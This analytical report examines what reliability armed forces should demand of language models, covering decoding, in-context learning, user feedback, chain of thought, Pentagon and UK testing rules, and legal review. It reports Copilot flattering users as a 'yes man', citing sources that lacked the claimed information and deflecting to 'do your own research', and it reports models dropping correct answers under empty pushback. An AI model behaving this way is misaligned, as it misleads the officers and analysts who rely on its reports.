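# Reliability requirements for language models in military use, and the objections to in-context learning and user feedback

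## How language models answer, adapt and are used by armed forces

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a passage, it continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok are chat products that run on such models. Since December 2025 the Pentagon has offered such models to its workforce through a website, GenAI.mil, which by September 2026 had drawn more than two million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

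Military staffs need reliable answers, and people disagree about which features of language models an armed force can accept. Johansson and Riihonen (2025) rejected chain-of-thought prompting, backtracking and user feedback in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, a paper for a NATO symposium. Those terms cover several different mechanisms, and what an armed force would have to test depends on the mechanism.

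A brigade headquarters, which commands a few thousand soldiers, could use a language model to condense forty overnight incident reports from its battalions into one page for the morning briefing. Johansson and Riihonen tried a similar task, in which Microsoft's Copilot turned the public transcript of a drone operation, thousands of lines long, into a coherent incident report. Larger American formations are already changing their routines around such tools. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a Pentagon team that streamlines workflows for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps.

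### How a model picks its words

Suppose one of the forty reports describes a vehicle that hit a mine and could no longer move. The model has so far written "One vehicle was". To go on, it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain. The scores depend on two things. One is the weights, the numbers that training has fixed. The other is the context, meaning all the text the model receives for this one answer: standing instructions, the conversation so far, the forty reports, and any other documents or tool results. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

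pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, a setting outside the model that controls how even the probabilities are.

Suppose there are only four candidates, "disabled", "damaged", "hit" and "destroyed", with the scores from Hydari and Iqbal's toy example: 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, which add up to 19.125. Dividing 12.182 by 19.125 gives "disabled" a probability of 0.637. The same scores give the following probabilities at other temperatures.

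| Temperature | disabled | damaged | hit | destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

Software called the decoder now picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it picks "disabled" every time. Sampling picks a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. With sampling, "destroyed" appears less than once in a thousand runs at temperature 0.5, about once in fifty at temperature 1, and about once in thirteen at temperature 2.

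Lowering the temperature makes the output more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, because it doesn't change the order in which the model ranks the candidates. If the model had given "destroyed" the highest score, a low temperature would have produced that error nearly every morning.

The model adds each chosen token to the context before choosing the next, so one unlucky choice affects later ones. After it writes "One vehicle was destroyed", a sentence about casualties or a replacement vehicle becomes more likely. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of twenty tokens, so nobody can test a model by listing everything it might write.

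Users do not always control the temperature. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Even greedy decoding may not produce identical text each time, because numerical details of the servers can slightly change the model's token scores.

### Memory, and four things people call learning

A deployed model is normally stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one request to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers that they always send the full conversational history, and OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each text request as "independent and stateless". When the brigade's operations officer types "shorten the second paragraph", the chat program sends the model the instructions, the forty reports, the first draft and the new request. The chat "remembers" earlier messages only because the program sends them again.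 Anthropic also allows developers to add replies to the history that the model never wrote, and the model continues from them as it would from real ones.

Suppliers can store the history on their own servers so that developers don't have to. Anthropic is testing a version that deletes the thread no more than an hour after its last use. OpenAI lets developers chain one response to the next, but it still bills all the earlier input as input, since the model has to process it again. A product can also carry material over from day to day. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, lists "persistent projects" among the features of Grok on GenAI.mil. A product can therefore retain information even if its model is stateless, so anyone who wants to know what shaped an answer has to look at both.

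The context is limited by the context window, which OpenAI defines as the maximum number of tokens in a single request, input and output together. Anthropic's *Migration guide* gives a default of one million tokens for Claude Opus 5. At a guess of 700 tokens per report, the brigade's forty reports take up 28,000 tokens. A year of them would take up about ten million, which is too many to fit.

People use the word "learning" for four processes, but only training and fine-tuning change the weights. In training, a developer runs vast amounts of text through the network and adjusts the weights so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher score. Fine-tuning continues this on a smaller, specialised set, which for the brigade might be several hundred raw reports, each paired with a summary that an officer approved. According to Johansson and Riihonen, customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud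 service supply such pairs, the service adjusts a small subset of the weights, and a separate set of examples is used to check the result. Fine-tuning produces a different model, and the change lasts for everyone who uses that model.

In-context learning does not change the model's weights. If staff put three good summaries at the top of the prompt, the page the model writes takes on their length, layout and abbreviations. Without those summaries in the prompt, the effect disappears. Retrieval, usually called retrieval-augmented generation, does not change the weights either. A program searches an index of the brigade's documents, such as last year's incident reports, and pastes the best matches into the context before the model starts to write. The model can therefore draw on a larger collection of documents than would fit in its context window, but the same question can get a different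 answer after someone adds a document to the index.

Engineers call a model frozen if its weights do not change after testing. A frozen model can still behave differently from one request to the next because the context differs.

Suppose the officer notices the word "destroyed" and types, "The vehicle was disabled. Keep to the wording of the reports." The next draft is right, and later drafts in the same session will probably stay closer to the reports, which is an example of in-context learning. The next day's session starts without the correction unless someone has saved it, and the neighbouring brigade never benefits from it.

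Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a different process. People rate or compare large numbers of answers. The developer usually trains a second model to predict those ratings, then adjusts the language model's weights so that it produces more of what people rate highly. This requires a training run, and an officer typing feedback into a chat does not start one. Johansson and Riihonen, however, equate having to give the model feedback with reinforcement learning.

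A thumbs-up button under an answer does not itself change the model's weights, but a supplier can collect the ratings and train on them. This creates a user feedback loop, in which users' ratings or corrections alter the model's later behaviour. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI promises that data from the site will not train its public or commercial models. The wording does not rule out using the data to train a model that serves only the government.

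### Written reasoning and going back

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. For the brigade, the model might write that reports 12 and 31 give the same grid reference, ten minutes apart, so they probably describe one incident. These tokens go into the context like any others, and the final page depends on them.

Until late 2024, users mostly got such reasoning through chain-of-thought prompting, which means telling the model to think step by step or showing it a few worked solutions. The Copilot that Johansson and Riihonen questioned ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a model of that period. Today's reasoning models write a chain of thought without being asked, because developers train them with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This training rewards correct results, and the model learns to write longer reasoning where that raises its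 success rate. Staff officers already have access to these models. Lopez quotes a Pentagon release that credits Grok with "adaptive reasoning modes (auto, fast and expert)". An armed force that wanted to avoid chains of thought would now have to turn the reasoning off or buy an older model.

Users cannot always read a model's reasoning. OpenAI lets developers receive it in encrypted form, which they can send back with the next request but cannot read. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a reasoning trace, visible or hidden, is itself a sequence of generated tokens. When those tokens are sampled, a longer trace gives two runs more places to diverge.

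Backtracking means going back to an earlier step and revising it. The model may do this within its own reasoning. For example, after merging reports 12 and 31, it may write that the two units were thirty kilometres apart and then separate the reports again. The user may also ask for a revision after reading a finished page that treats the two incidents as one. In both cases, the earlier tokens normally stay in the context and the revision comes after them. The model's own revision happens before anyone sees the page, whereas a user can request one only if somebody knows the reports well enough to notice the mistake. Johansson and Riihonen mostly encountered backtracking requested by the user. They spent several rounds pointing out wrong sources to Copilot, which failed to correct them and finally suggested that they do their own research.

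### Military uses, ordered by what an error costs

Johansson and Riihonen sort military uses of language models into ten fields, including training materials, logistics and situation reports, medicine and surveillance. Sorting the uses by what happens when the output is wrong is more useful for deciding how reliable a model must be.

Summarising and drafting require the least reliability. OpenAI expects its military users to summarise policy documents, draft contracting papers and produce internal reports and compliance checklists. Officials have also used GenAI.mil to generate reports to Congress, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). The site's three chat products are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). A mistake in this work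 wastes time or money or causes embarrassment, and a careful reader can usually find it by checking the original document.

In intelligence analysis, analysts use the model to find patterns across many reports, messages and translations. An error here creates a false belief about the enemy, and it is harder to catch because no single document contains the right answer. During their session on surveillance, Johansson and Riihonen found that Copilot cited sources that did not contain the information it attributed to them. A hurried analyst who does not open the source passes the error on as a finding.

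Errors in planning commit people, fuel and time to the wrong thing, but "planning" covers many kinds of work. The Pentagon release that Lopez quotes lists it with policy, logistics and administration as "document-heavy unclassified work". Some of the research that Johansson and Riihonen cite used language models to generate and compare courses of action for a military operation. A single reliability requirement for all planning would be too strict for a conference schedule or too lax for a plan of attack.

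Targeting support helps people find, choose and rank what to strike, so an error can kill the wrong people. The main American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data streams and intelligence for commanders. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that its users have doubled since January to more than 100,000, and that a senior official credited it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the figure for the first day above 1,000, or about one strike every minute and a half. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what their programmers intended, and that the humans behind them may be unable to keep up. Harper does not specify what part, if any, a language model plays in Maven, so these figures are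 not evidence of how accurate language models are, though they give an idea of how little time people might have to check a model's output.

Weapon control demands the most reliability, because the output goes to a weapon as a command and there may be nobody in between to stop it. Johansson and Riihonen cite research on drones controlled by a language model in real time, but they think such models should assist people and are poorly suited to real-time work. Anthropic's Claude was due to join GenAI.mil, but Vincent reports that the contract broke down because the company insisted on terms that would rule out lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon demanded access for all lawful purposes.

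A task can move up this scale without changing if its output is put to a different use. Suppose one of the forty reports mentions that a family has returned to a farmhouse near the road, and the model leaves this out of its summary. If the summary is only used to open the morning briefing, the omission does little harm, and anyone who wants more detail can ask for the report. If the officers who select targets work from the same summary that afternoon, the family may be killed because of the omission.

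## The case for fixed and repeatable behaviour

If officers might choose targets from a model's summaries, a strict buyer would want a guarantee before fielding it that the same reports will always produce the same summary, and that the summary will be right the first time without anyone steering the model. Johansson and Riihonen hold a version of this view, which they formed during a series of conversations with one chatbot.

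### The conversations with Copilot

Johansson and Riihonen started from a list of military uses that ChatGPT had produced for an earlier paper. They asked Copilot about each item in turn until they had run out of ways to get anything new. They covered ten areas and repeated conversations on other days. They mostly asked what language models could do for an armed force and only occasionally gave Copilot a task to do.

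Copilot's answers changed from day to day. It first listed manuals, operational reports and policy documents as material worth summarising. On another day, the list also included field exercises and virtual-reality simulations. Small changes to a prompt, such as asking for two examples instead of one, could produce a different set of uses. In the session on intelligence analysis, Copilot would not process PDF files, though it handled them without trouble later. Within a single conversation, it listed wargames as a good use for language models and then described the models as unsuitable.

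They call Copilot a "yes man" because it initially described almost any proposal as realistic, including monitoring web traffic in real time and using a cloud service where there is no connection. Chain-of-thought prompting did not fix this, and only a long back-and-forth produced more sober answers. In one exchange, Copilot cited irrelevant sources for its claims about military record-tracking systems and ended up telling them to do their own research. During the surveillance session, each request for a correction made the answers worse.

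Copilot did well when they gave it text to work on. It condensed a handbook, a mission report and the drone transcript, and it changed the length and format of its summaries several times without losing the main points. They conclude that armed forces could adopt many such applications with little development work.

They say in one sentence that chain of thought and backtracking "done for research purposes are not acceptable in military context", and that having to give the model feedback is also unacceptable. They connect this with operational reliability, consistent results and fewer hallucinations (invented claims stated with confidence), but they don't explain the connection. Four arguments could support the connection, and other writers have made parts of them at greater length.

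### No time to coax an answer

Targeting staff in a war cannot spend an afternoon getting a chatbot to a sensible answer, as a researcher can. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude through Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. The reported pace was about 340 targets a day, or roughly one every four minutes. Many people work on targets in parallel, so four minutes is not the actual time spent on each, but every round of correction still uses time that somebody could have spent checking.

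*Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a 2025 position paper by Cummings, gives the fullest published version of this argument. Cummings, an engineering professor who studies drones and self-driving cars, writes that self-driving cars still depend on remote staff who step in when the software makes a wrong decision or none at all. She expects that weapons will leave no time for people to intervene. In her view, adding supervisors would not solve the problem either. False information under time pressure overloads them, and overloaded operators tend to follow the machine's recommendation without question, which is known as automation bias.

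This is a good argument against relying on users' corrections in fast work. It applies much less to the brigade's morning page, which staff can prepare and check overnight. It is also a weak argument against a model's own chain of thought, which takes seconds or minutes but doesn't need anyone's attention. That delay could rule out reasoning in a missile defence system, but it would hardly matter in a planning cell.

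### Only a user who knows the answer can correct it

Johansson and Riihonen could get Copilot to retract its claim that language models suit real-time traffic monitoring because they already knew the claim was wrong. An analyst who asks what a set of intercepted messages means doesn't know the answer, so she can only tell the model that she doubts its response.

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, tested how four models respond when their answers to 200 mathematics and reasoning questions are challenged. After each answer, right or wrong, they replied "Are you sure?" and, in a separate run from the same answer, "You are wrong!" The table shows how many of the 200 answers were correct at first and after each reply.

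| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

Asking GPT-5.2 "Are you sure?" turned 72 right answers into wrong ones and corrected only 6, so an officer who asked it as a routine check would have done harm twelve times for every time it helped. *Not One Belief* (2026) similarly reports that, on short factual questions, empty challenges turned correct answers into wrong ones, while neither challenges nor repeated questions corrected wrong answers. According to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), models cannot reliably revise their own errors without an outside signal, such as a tool's output.

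Some evidence counts against a blanket ban. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that even a challenge that contains no information can help a model correct itself, provided the model is allowed to reason before it replies. If so, forbidding the chain of thought would make users' challenges more dangerous.

Models also differ in how readily they give in to pushback. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed the same conversations with and without a line of pushback and measured how much more often models changed their verdicts when it was included. They tested eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra, in about 760,000 replays. On 240 short moral cases, a fairly confident contrary opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed verdicts by 38 percentage points but left Claude Opus 5's unchanged. How far a model gave way to a stated opinion barely predicted how far it gave way to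 mere doubt. On arithmetic, where there is a right answer, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without writing out any working. A buyer therefore has to test the particular model with the kinds of pushback its users will give.

Even when the user knows the truth, backtracking can make a model's answers worse, because the abandoned material stays in the context. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them over several messages. Performance fell by 39% on average across fifteen models. Most of the loss was in reliability, meaning the gap between a model's best and worst attempts widened. The models tended to guess at a full solution too early and then rely on that guess.

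*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a user considers a change and then rejects it. In one example, a user buying four bags considers buying two, then decides to stay with four. The correct total is still $300, but a model may answer $150, the price of two. Across 414 tasks and eight models, accuracy was 92% when one message held the whole task, 55% when the same details arrived over several messages, and 47% when the user also proposed a change and rejected it. Similarly, the brigade's officer might ask whether reports 12 and 31 describe one incident, decide that they don't, and still get a page that partly treats them as one. These figures suggest that it is safer to start a new session with complete instructions than to correct the model in the same conversation.

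Suppliers can reduce the performance loss that models show in multi-turn conversations. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna kept at least 85% accuracy on programming tasks however the conversation went. *Found in Conversation* (2026) used extra training to recover between 75 and 100% of the loss in several open models.

### Certifying behaviour that shifts

Tests cover a sample of the cases a system will meet, so ten thousand trials of the brigade's summariser help the commander predict how it will handle tomorrow's page only if it still behaves as it did in the trials. Each user correction puts the model in a context that the testers may never have tried, and if feedback is used to update the weights, the model is no longer the one they tested.

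*Assured autonomy* (2025) distinguishes drafting, where plausible text is enough, from tasks such as scheduling tightly linked activities or enforcing a safety rule without exceptions. In those tasks, "plausibility does not substitute for assurance" because the output must satisfy fixed conditions every time.

Cummings adds that earlier machines became trustworthy through slow testing. Military drones went through thirty years of development before the Predator deployed in 1995, and testing showed engineers where the aircraft failed. Generative AI reached the market after about six years, with no military development. She thinks nobody yet understands how it fails, and she cites a 2023 crash in which a self-driving Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its laser sensors should have made the crash almost impossible. They had detected the bus, but the software had filtered out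 its rear half. She wants a ban on generative AI in weapon control, and in safety-critical systems generally, until researchers can predict hallucinations and developers have physical test ranges.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, gives better evidence of shifting behaviour than the Copilot sessions. It tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios, with variations, and ran every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the model chose among five options, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of these prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in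 others, variation that a tester running each prompt once would have missed.

The runs were not strictly identical because the researchers shuffled the options each time, though they found that the order had only a modest effect. They also set the temperature at 1, and a lower setting would probably have produced more agreement. They had no human answers for comparison, so nobody knows how often five experienced planners would have agreed.

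The results also show that repeatability alone guarantees little. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, so a buyer who selected only for consistency would have picked it, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

Cummings overstates her case when she writes that neural networks give a different output every time they run, even on the same input. Greedy decoding removes most of that variation in a language model. Much of her evidence is also old, such as the finding that GPT-4 succeeded in only about 12% of planning attempts. Her point about certification doesn't depend on those figures, because even with a lower average error rate, a commander still can't know when the next error will come. But that point concerns weapons and other systems that can kill. She accepts generative AI for translation, brainstorming and back-office work, which make up a good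 part of what military staffs now use it for.

### A record that someone can replay

Suppose a model summarises forty reports but leaves out a family living in a farmhouse, and the family dies as a result. An investigator will want to know what the model received, what it wrote and who relied on it. If the system is repeatable, she can feed in the same reports, get the same summary, and then change one report at a time to find out what caused the omission. If an officer had the model revise the summary over four drafts, she needs the whole conversation, and even then a second run may not reproduce the omission.

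*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes the related "predictability problem", in which people find it hard to anticipate what such a system will do in the field, even when it works as designed. It treats this as a threat to meaningful human control. A commander is hard to hold responsible for an output they could not have foreseen, and software cannot be held responsible at all.

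The argument combines two requirements that an armed force can separate, complete records and repeatable behaviour. To establish what happened, the investigator needs a complete log, which can hold four drafts and the officer's corrections as easily as one page. She needs repeatability only to test the cause by experiment. Courts and boards of inquiry manage without such tests when the adviser was a human staff officer. The need for accountability therefore supports strict logging of every session, including any reasoning text the supplier discloses, which may or may not explain the answer. It supports a ban on user feedback only where feedback changes the weights and nobody has kept the earlier version.

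### What one chatbot can show

The Copilot study gives little support to the case for fixed and repeatable behaviour. Johansson and Riihonen examined one product, had no control condition, and did not count how often anything went wrong. When they repeated a conversation, they sometimes changed the wording, and Copilot was searching the live web, so its context could differ from one day to the next. They write that the context window, hallucination and bias cannot explain the contradictions, but they leave out random sampling, which they describe later in the paper.

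Asking a chatbot what chatbots are good for is also a poor test of how well it does the work. It shows how the product answers loose questions about itself. The same product did well on the concrete summarising tasks. Its underlying model, GPT-4 Turbo, has long been superseded. The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT arrived more than a year after the symposium. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes it as the product of months of security testing.

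The main problem with the paper's rejection is its wording. It never defines backtracking, so it is unclear whether it objects to a model revising its own reasoning or to a user having to ask for a revision. Its complaint about chain-of-thought prompting is that it failed to make Copilot less agreeable, which is a reason to expect little from the technique but not to forbid it. The paper treats feedback as reinforcement learning, yet it also explains that the model is stateless and quotes Microsoft's assurance that prompts do not train it. Elsewhere it describes putting examples in the prompt, which is in-context learning, as the usual way to adapt a model to a new task. The summaries it praises also include several that Copilot reworked at the researchers' request.

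## The case for testing the system and limiting its use

The main American and British rules on military AI allow some variation in a system's output and control the conditions in which that variation could do harm. An armed force defines what the system is for, tests it for that use, makes a person responsible for the result, and tests it again when something changes.

Two good summaries of the brigade's forty reports can be worded differently, so testers would count serious mistakes instead of comparing wording. If five summaries in a thousand failed to mention civilians near a road, a commander might accept that rate for a morning briefing but not for choosing targets. On this view, the model may reason before it answers and officers may correct its drafts, as long as the testers included both when they tested the system.

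### What the Pentagon requires of weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Once activated, autonomous weapons can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, while semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed drones or systems that are not weapon systems, so the chat products on GenAI.mil and the brigade's summariser fall outside it.

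Targeting support is harder to classify. A weapon system still counts as semi-autonomous if its software finds, points out or ranks possible targets, as long as the operator decides what to engage. A language model built into such a weapon would come under the directive. If the same model ran on a headquarters computer and produced a list that officers later passed to an artillery unit, the Pentagon could argue that it was office software. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

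The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or consult the operator. Its technologies and data sources must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The Pentagon defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, but gives no figure for what is acceptable.

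Testing continues after the weapon has passed its first operational test and evaluation, a test under realistic conditions with the people who will use it. Any later change must go through suitable tests to confirm that the critical safety features still work. Testers also look for new "operating states", or conditions that the system can be in, and test each one. This works for a missile with a few modes, but every new context can put a language model in a condition that nobody has tried, so testers can only check a sample of its possible conditions.

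The directive also requires three senior officials to verify, before most autonomous weapons enter service, that tests have shown engineers can change the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. If a weapon starts to mistake ambulances for army trucks, for example, its users need it fixed within days.

This requirement offers little support for using a weapon that learns from its operator during a battle. Engineers can test a new version before they release it, but a weapon that updates itself in combat would act on the change before they could test it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in an urgent case, but the waiver does not cover the directive's separate testing requirements.

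### The five principles

AI in weapons must also follow the five AI Ethical Principles that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. These apply to the department's AI generally, so they also cover the brigade's summariser. Personnel must use appropriate judgement and answer for how they develop and use AI ("responsible"), and the department must take deliberate steps against unintended bias ("equitable"). A system must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people must be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways ("governable").

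The "traceable" principle requires the relevant personnel to understand the technology, how developers built it and how it operates. The methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation must be transparent and open to audit. The brigade's staff would need to know which model they are using, what standing instructions it receives and which documents it can search. The principle does not require anyone to explain why the model wrote "destroyed" instead of "disabled".

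It does not expressly require a log of every session either, though anyone investigating the farmhouse deaths would need one. A force that wants to be able to do this kind of audit has to require it in its own rules or its contract with the supplier.

The reliability requirement has two parts. AI must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department must test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as the system is in service. A general chatbot fits this requirement badly because its users can ask it about anything from leave forms to enemy intentions. The department could test a model for a specific use, such as summarising incident reports for the morning briefing, but the results would be little help in predicting how well the same model drafts a plan of attack.

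### A testing manual that leaves out language models

In December 2024 the Pentagon's operational test office turned such requirements into procedures. Its *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (DoD Manual 5000.101, 2024) keeps the data that developers use separate from the data that testers use.

| Data set | Purpose | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Developers |
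| Validation | Checking what it has learned and tuning its settings | Developers |
| Test | Assessing the finished model | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Judging how it will perform in operations | Testers only |

A developer who has seen the test can, even without meaning to, build a model that does well on it and poorly elsewhere. The independent set therefore shares no examples with the others. It has to resemble real operations and also contain faulty inputs and situations unlike those in the training data. For the brigade, testers might hold back three months of incident reports, garble a few, and add some about a kind of attack the unit has never faced. They would extend the set as the war changed.

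Testers of a commercial language model may struggle to show that the independent set is really independent. The manual tells them to seek access to training data and trained parameters through the contract, but suppliers have commercial reasons to refuse. Testers can avoid this problem by using unpublished reports written after the supplier finished training, which the model cannot have seen.

Test plans must state when and how often the model will be retrained, and must require versions of both the data and the model to be kept, so that a tester can find out what changed if the summaries suddenly get worse. For a language model, the record must cover the whole configuration, which is everything that determines behaviour: weights, standing instructions, retrieved data, memory, tools, settings, serving software and hardware. Two brigades that use the same weights with different instructions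 are running different configurations.

Performance can also fall when nobody has changed the system. The manual requires testers to enable timely detection of data drift, which occurs when inputs in the field stop resembling those in the tests. If the brigade moves from farmland into a city, its reports will describe stairwells and apartment blocks, and the old test results will become a poor guide to the system's performance. Testers must also support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode when a system performs badly. Being able to return to an earlier version would also help a force that let users' ratings alter a model's weights, provided that it or its supplier had kept the old weights.

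None of this officially applies to language models, because the test office excluded generative AI, reinforcement learning and other advanced methods from the manual. It promised to update the manual once test procedures for these methods have matured. Language models are generative AI, and reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning. Yet the manual lists hallucinations among the problems that test plans must account for.

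The exclusion still stood in July 2026, when *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list of the renamed Department of War, showed the manual with its original date and no changes. By then, GenAI.mil had been offering language models to the workforce for half a year.

For systems still in development, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends early tests of emergent behaviour, how people and machines work together, and "calibrated trust", which means that users trust a system about as much as its reliability justifies. A brigade could use these methods and most of the manual's.

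Still, the exclusion is a problem for anyone who answers the strict buyer by proposing to test the system. Cummings argues that nobody yet knows how to certify generative AI for weapons, and in late 2024 the Pentagon's test office considered its procedures for such systems immature. The office was judging the procedures and did not report that language models had failed a test.

### Britain's rules for language models and systems that learn

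The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers far more than weapons. Its scope includes language models in personnel management and AI that helps staff develop courses of action or plan logistics. It excludes common office tools where the material they produce carries little risk, and gives as an example Microsoft's Copilot, the product that Johansson and Riihonen questioned.

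The same summary could therefore be exempt when it is used in a morning briefing and covered when officers use it to choose targets. The ministry requires a new review of human control and responsibility when the context of use changes. But somebody has to notice the change, and people don't tend to monitor exempt office tools.

The ministry rejects the strict buyer's demand on reliability. It defines reliable operation as behaviour that achieves the intended outcome within acceptable performance criteria, which "does not mean that outputs are entirely predictable". It also concedes that AI may make errors even in the conditions it was designed for. It therefore requires limits on the system's behaviour, which may concern place, time or function. It also requires performance targets, and a team must show, with a confidence that matches the risk, that the system meets them.

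An AI system can be compared with people doing the same task. If AI takes over route planning, a team may argue that the risk of failure is no greater than when staff planned routes by hand. This is a fair test, but it needs data on human performance, which armed forces may not have and which Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues lacked in their study of escalation.

British policy also requires less explanation than Directive 3000.09. The UK Ministry of Defence says that it can be impossible to explain a machine-learning system's individual decisions in terms a person would understand, and that the system's performance is what matters. But an investigator can't learn from good average performance why one summary left out a family. The ministry partly makes up for this with human checks. A subject expert should check AI output that supports important or risky decisions, and documents made with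 AI must be labelled. Checking output this way at the pace of the campaign against Iran would require many experts.

JSP 936 does not forbid systems that learn in service. If a team expects to modify AI in place, for instance through online learning (updating a model while it is in use), its plans should set out how it will control the changes and maintain confidence in the system. After an update, the team must test both existing and new behaviour. This includes regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that what worked before still works. They guard against catastrophic forgetting, where training on new material wipes out an older ability. For example, a model that the brigade fine-tuned on reports from the city might get worse at describing mine strikes on country roads.

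The ministry even suggests considering training in which people and AI learn from each other's behaviour. This is a user feedback loop, which Johansson and Riihonen told a NATO audience was unacceptable. The ministry, which belongs to a NATO member, allows it on conditions. The main condition is that each team of people and AI needs its own assurance, which takes a lot of work. If twenty units each taught their own copy of a model, the ministry would have to check twenty systems.

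The rule on updates fits changes to the weights better than changes to the context. When an officer corrects a draft in the chat, no engineer has issued an update and no one will run a regression test. Testers can prepare for this only by including typical corrections in their original trials.

### Legal review of a weapon that changes

Government lawyers check whether a new weapon complies with the law of war before an armed force uses it. The Department of Defense requires this review before it acquires or modifies a weapon, so a system that changes after its review needs a new one. For autonomous weapons that require senior approval, lawyers complete a preliminary review before formal development and a second review before fielding.

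Senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon again if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what they approved. The directive does not define "substantially". New colours on the operator's screen would presumably not require another review, but new weights that change which vehicles the weapon treats as tanks probably would. Somebody has to judge the cases in between, and the developer who wants to ship the update may know the most about it.

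If a weapon learned continuously, lawyers would never have a finished modification to review. They could treat each update as a new modification, which in practice would stop the learning. Or they could review the limits on learning in advance: which behaviour may change, how far, and what test the changed system must pass before it is used. British policy is compatible with the second approach. It requires legal advice at the start of an AI project and at relevant later stages, and procedures that keep behaviour acceptable where a team intends to modify the AI. But lawyers can approve limits only if engineers can show that the limits hold, which is difficult for a language model whose behaviour depends on its context.

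The reviews under Directive 3000.09 cover weapons, so a chatbot that helps staff write a target list would not get one. The law of war still governs the strike that follows.

### Deciding what a language model is for

In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) review headquarters software of that sort. These decision support systems analyse information or suggest actions, while a person makes the decision. The researchers want commanders to ask how clearly the system's use is defined, whether its training data supports its conclusions, and how its operators understand its output.

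One well-defined tool that Probasco and colleagues give as an example calculates which areas an observer, such as a sniper, can see from a given point. It does one task, and testers can check its answers. Demonstrations of language models as an all-purpose "battle buddy" are at the other extreme. In these, the user converses with a model that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, suggests courses of action and sends commands to a drone. Probasco and colleagues do not object in principle to using language models for decision support, but they worry that operators who talk to such a system as they would to a companion will push it into untested tasks.

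Training data limits how reliable a model can be, and testing can reveal that limit but not remove it. A model that learned to spot flooded buildings in aerial images of Houston may fail in Germany, where the landscape looks different. Predicting an uprising is even harder, because there are at most a few hundred historical cases to learn from and people do not follow physical laws as the weather does. A commander could reasonably let a model collect reports of unrest but not forecast a revolt.

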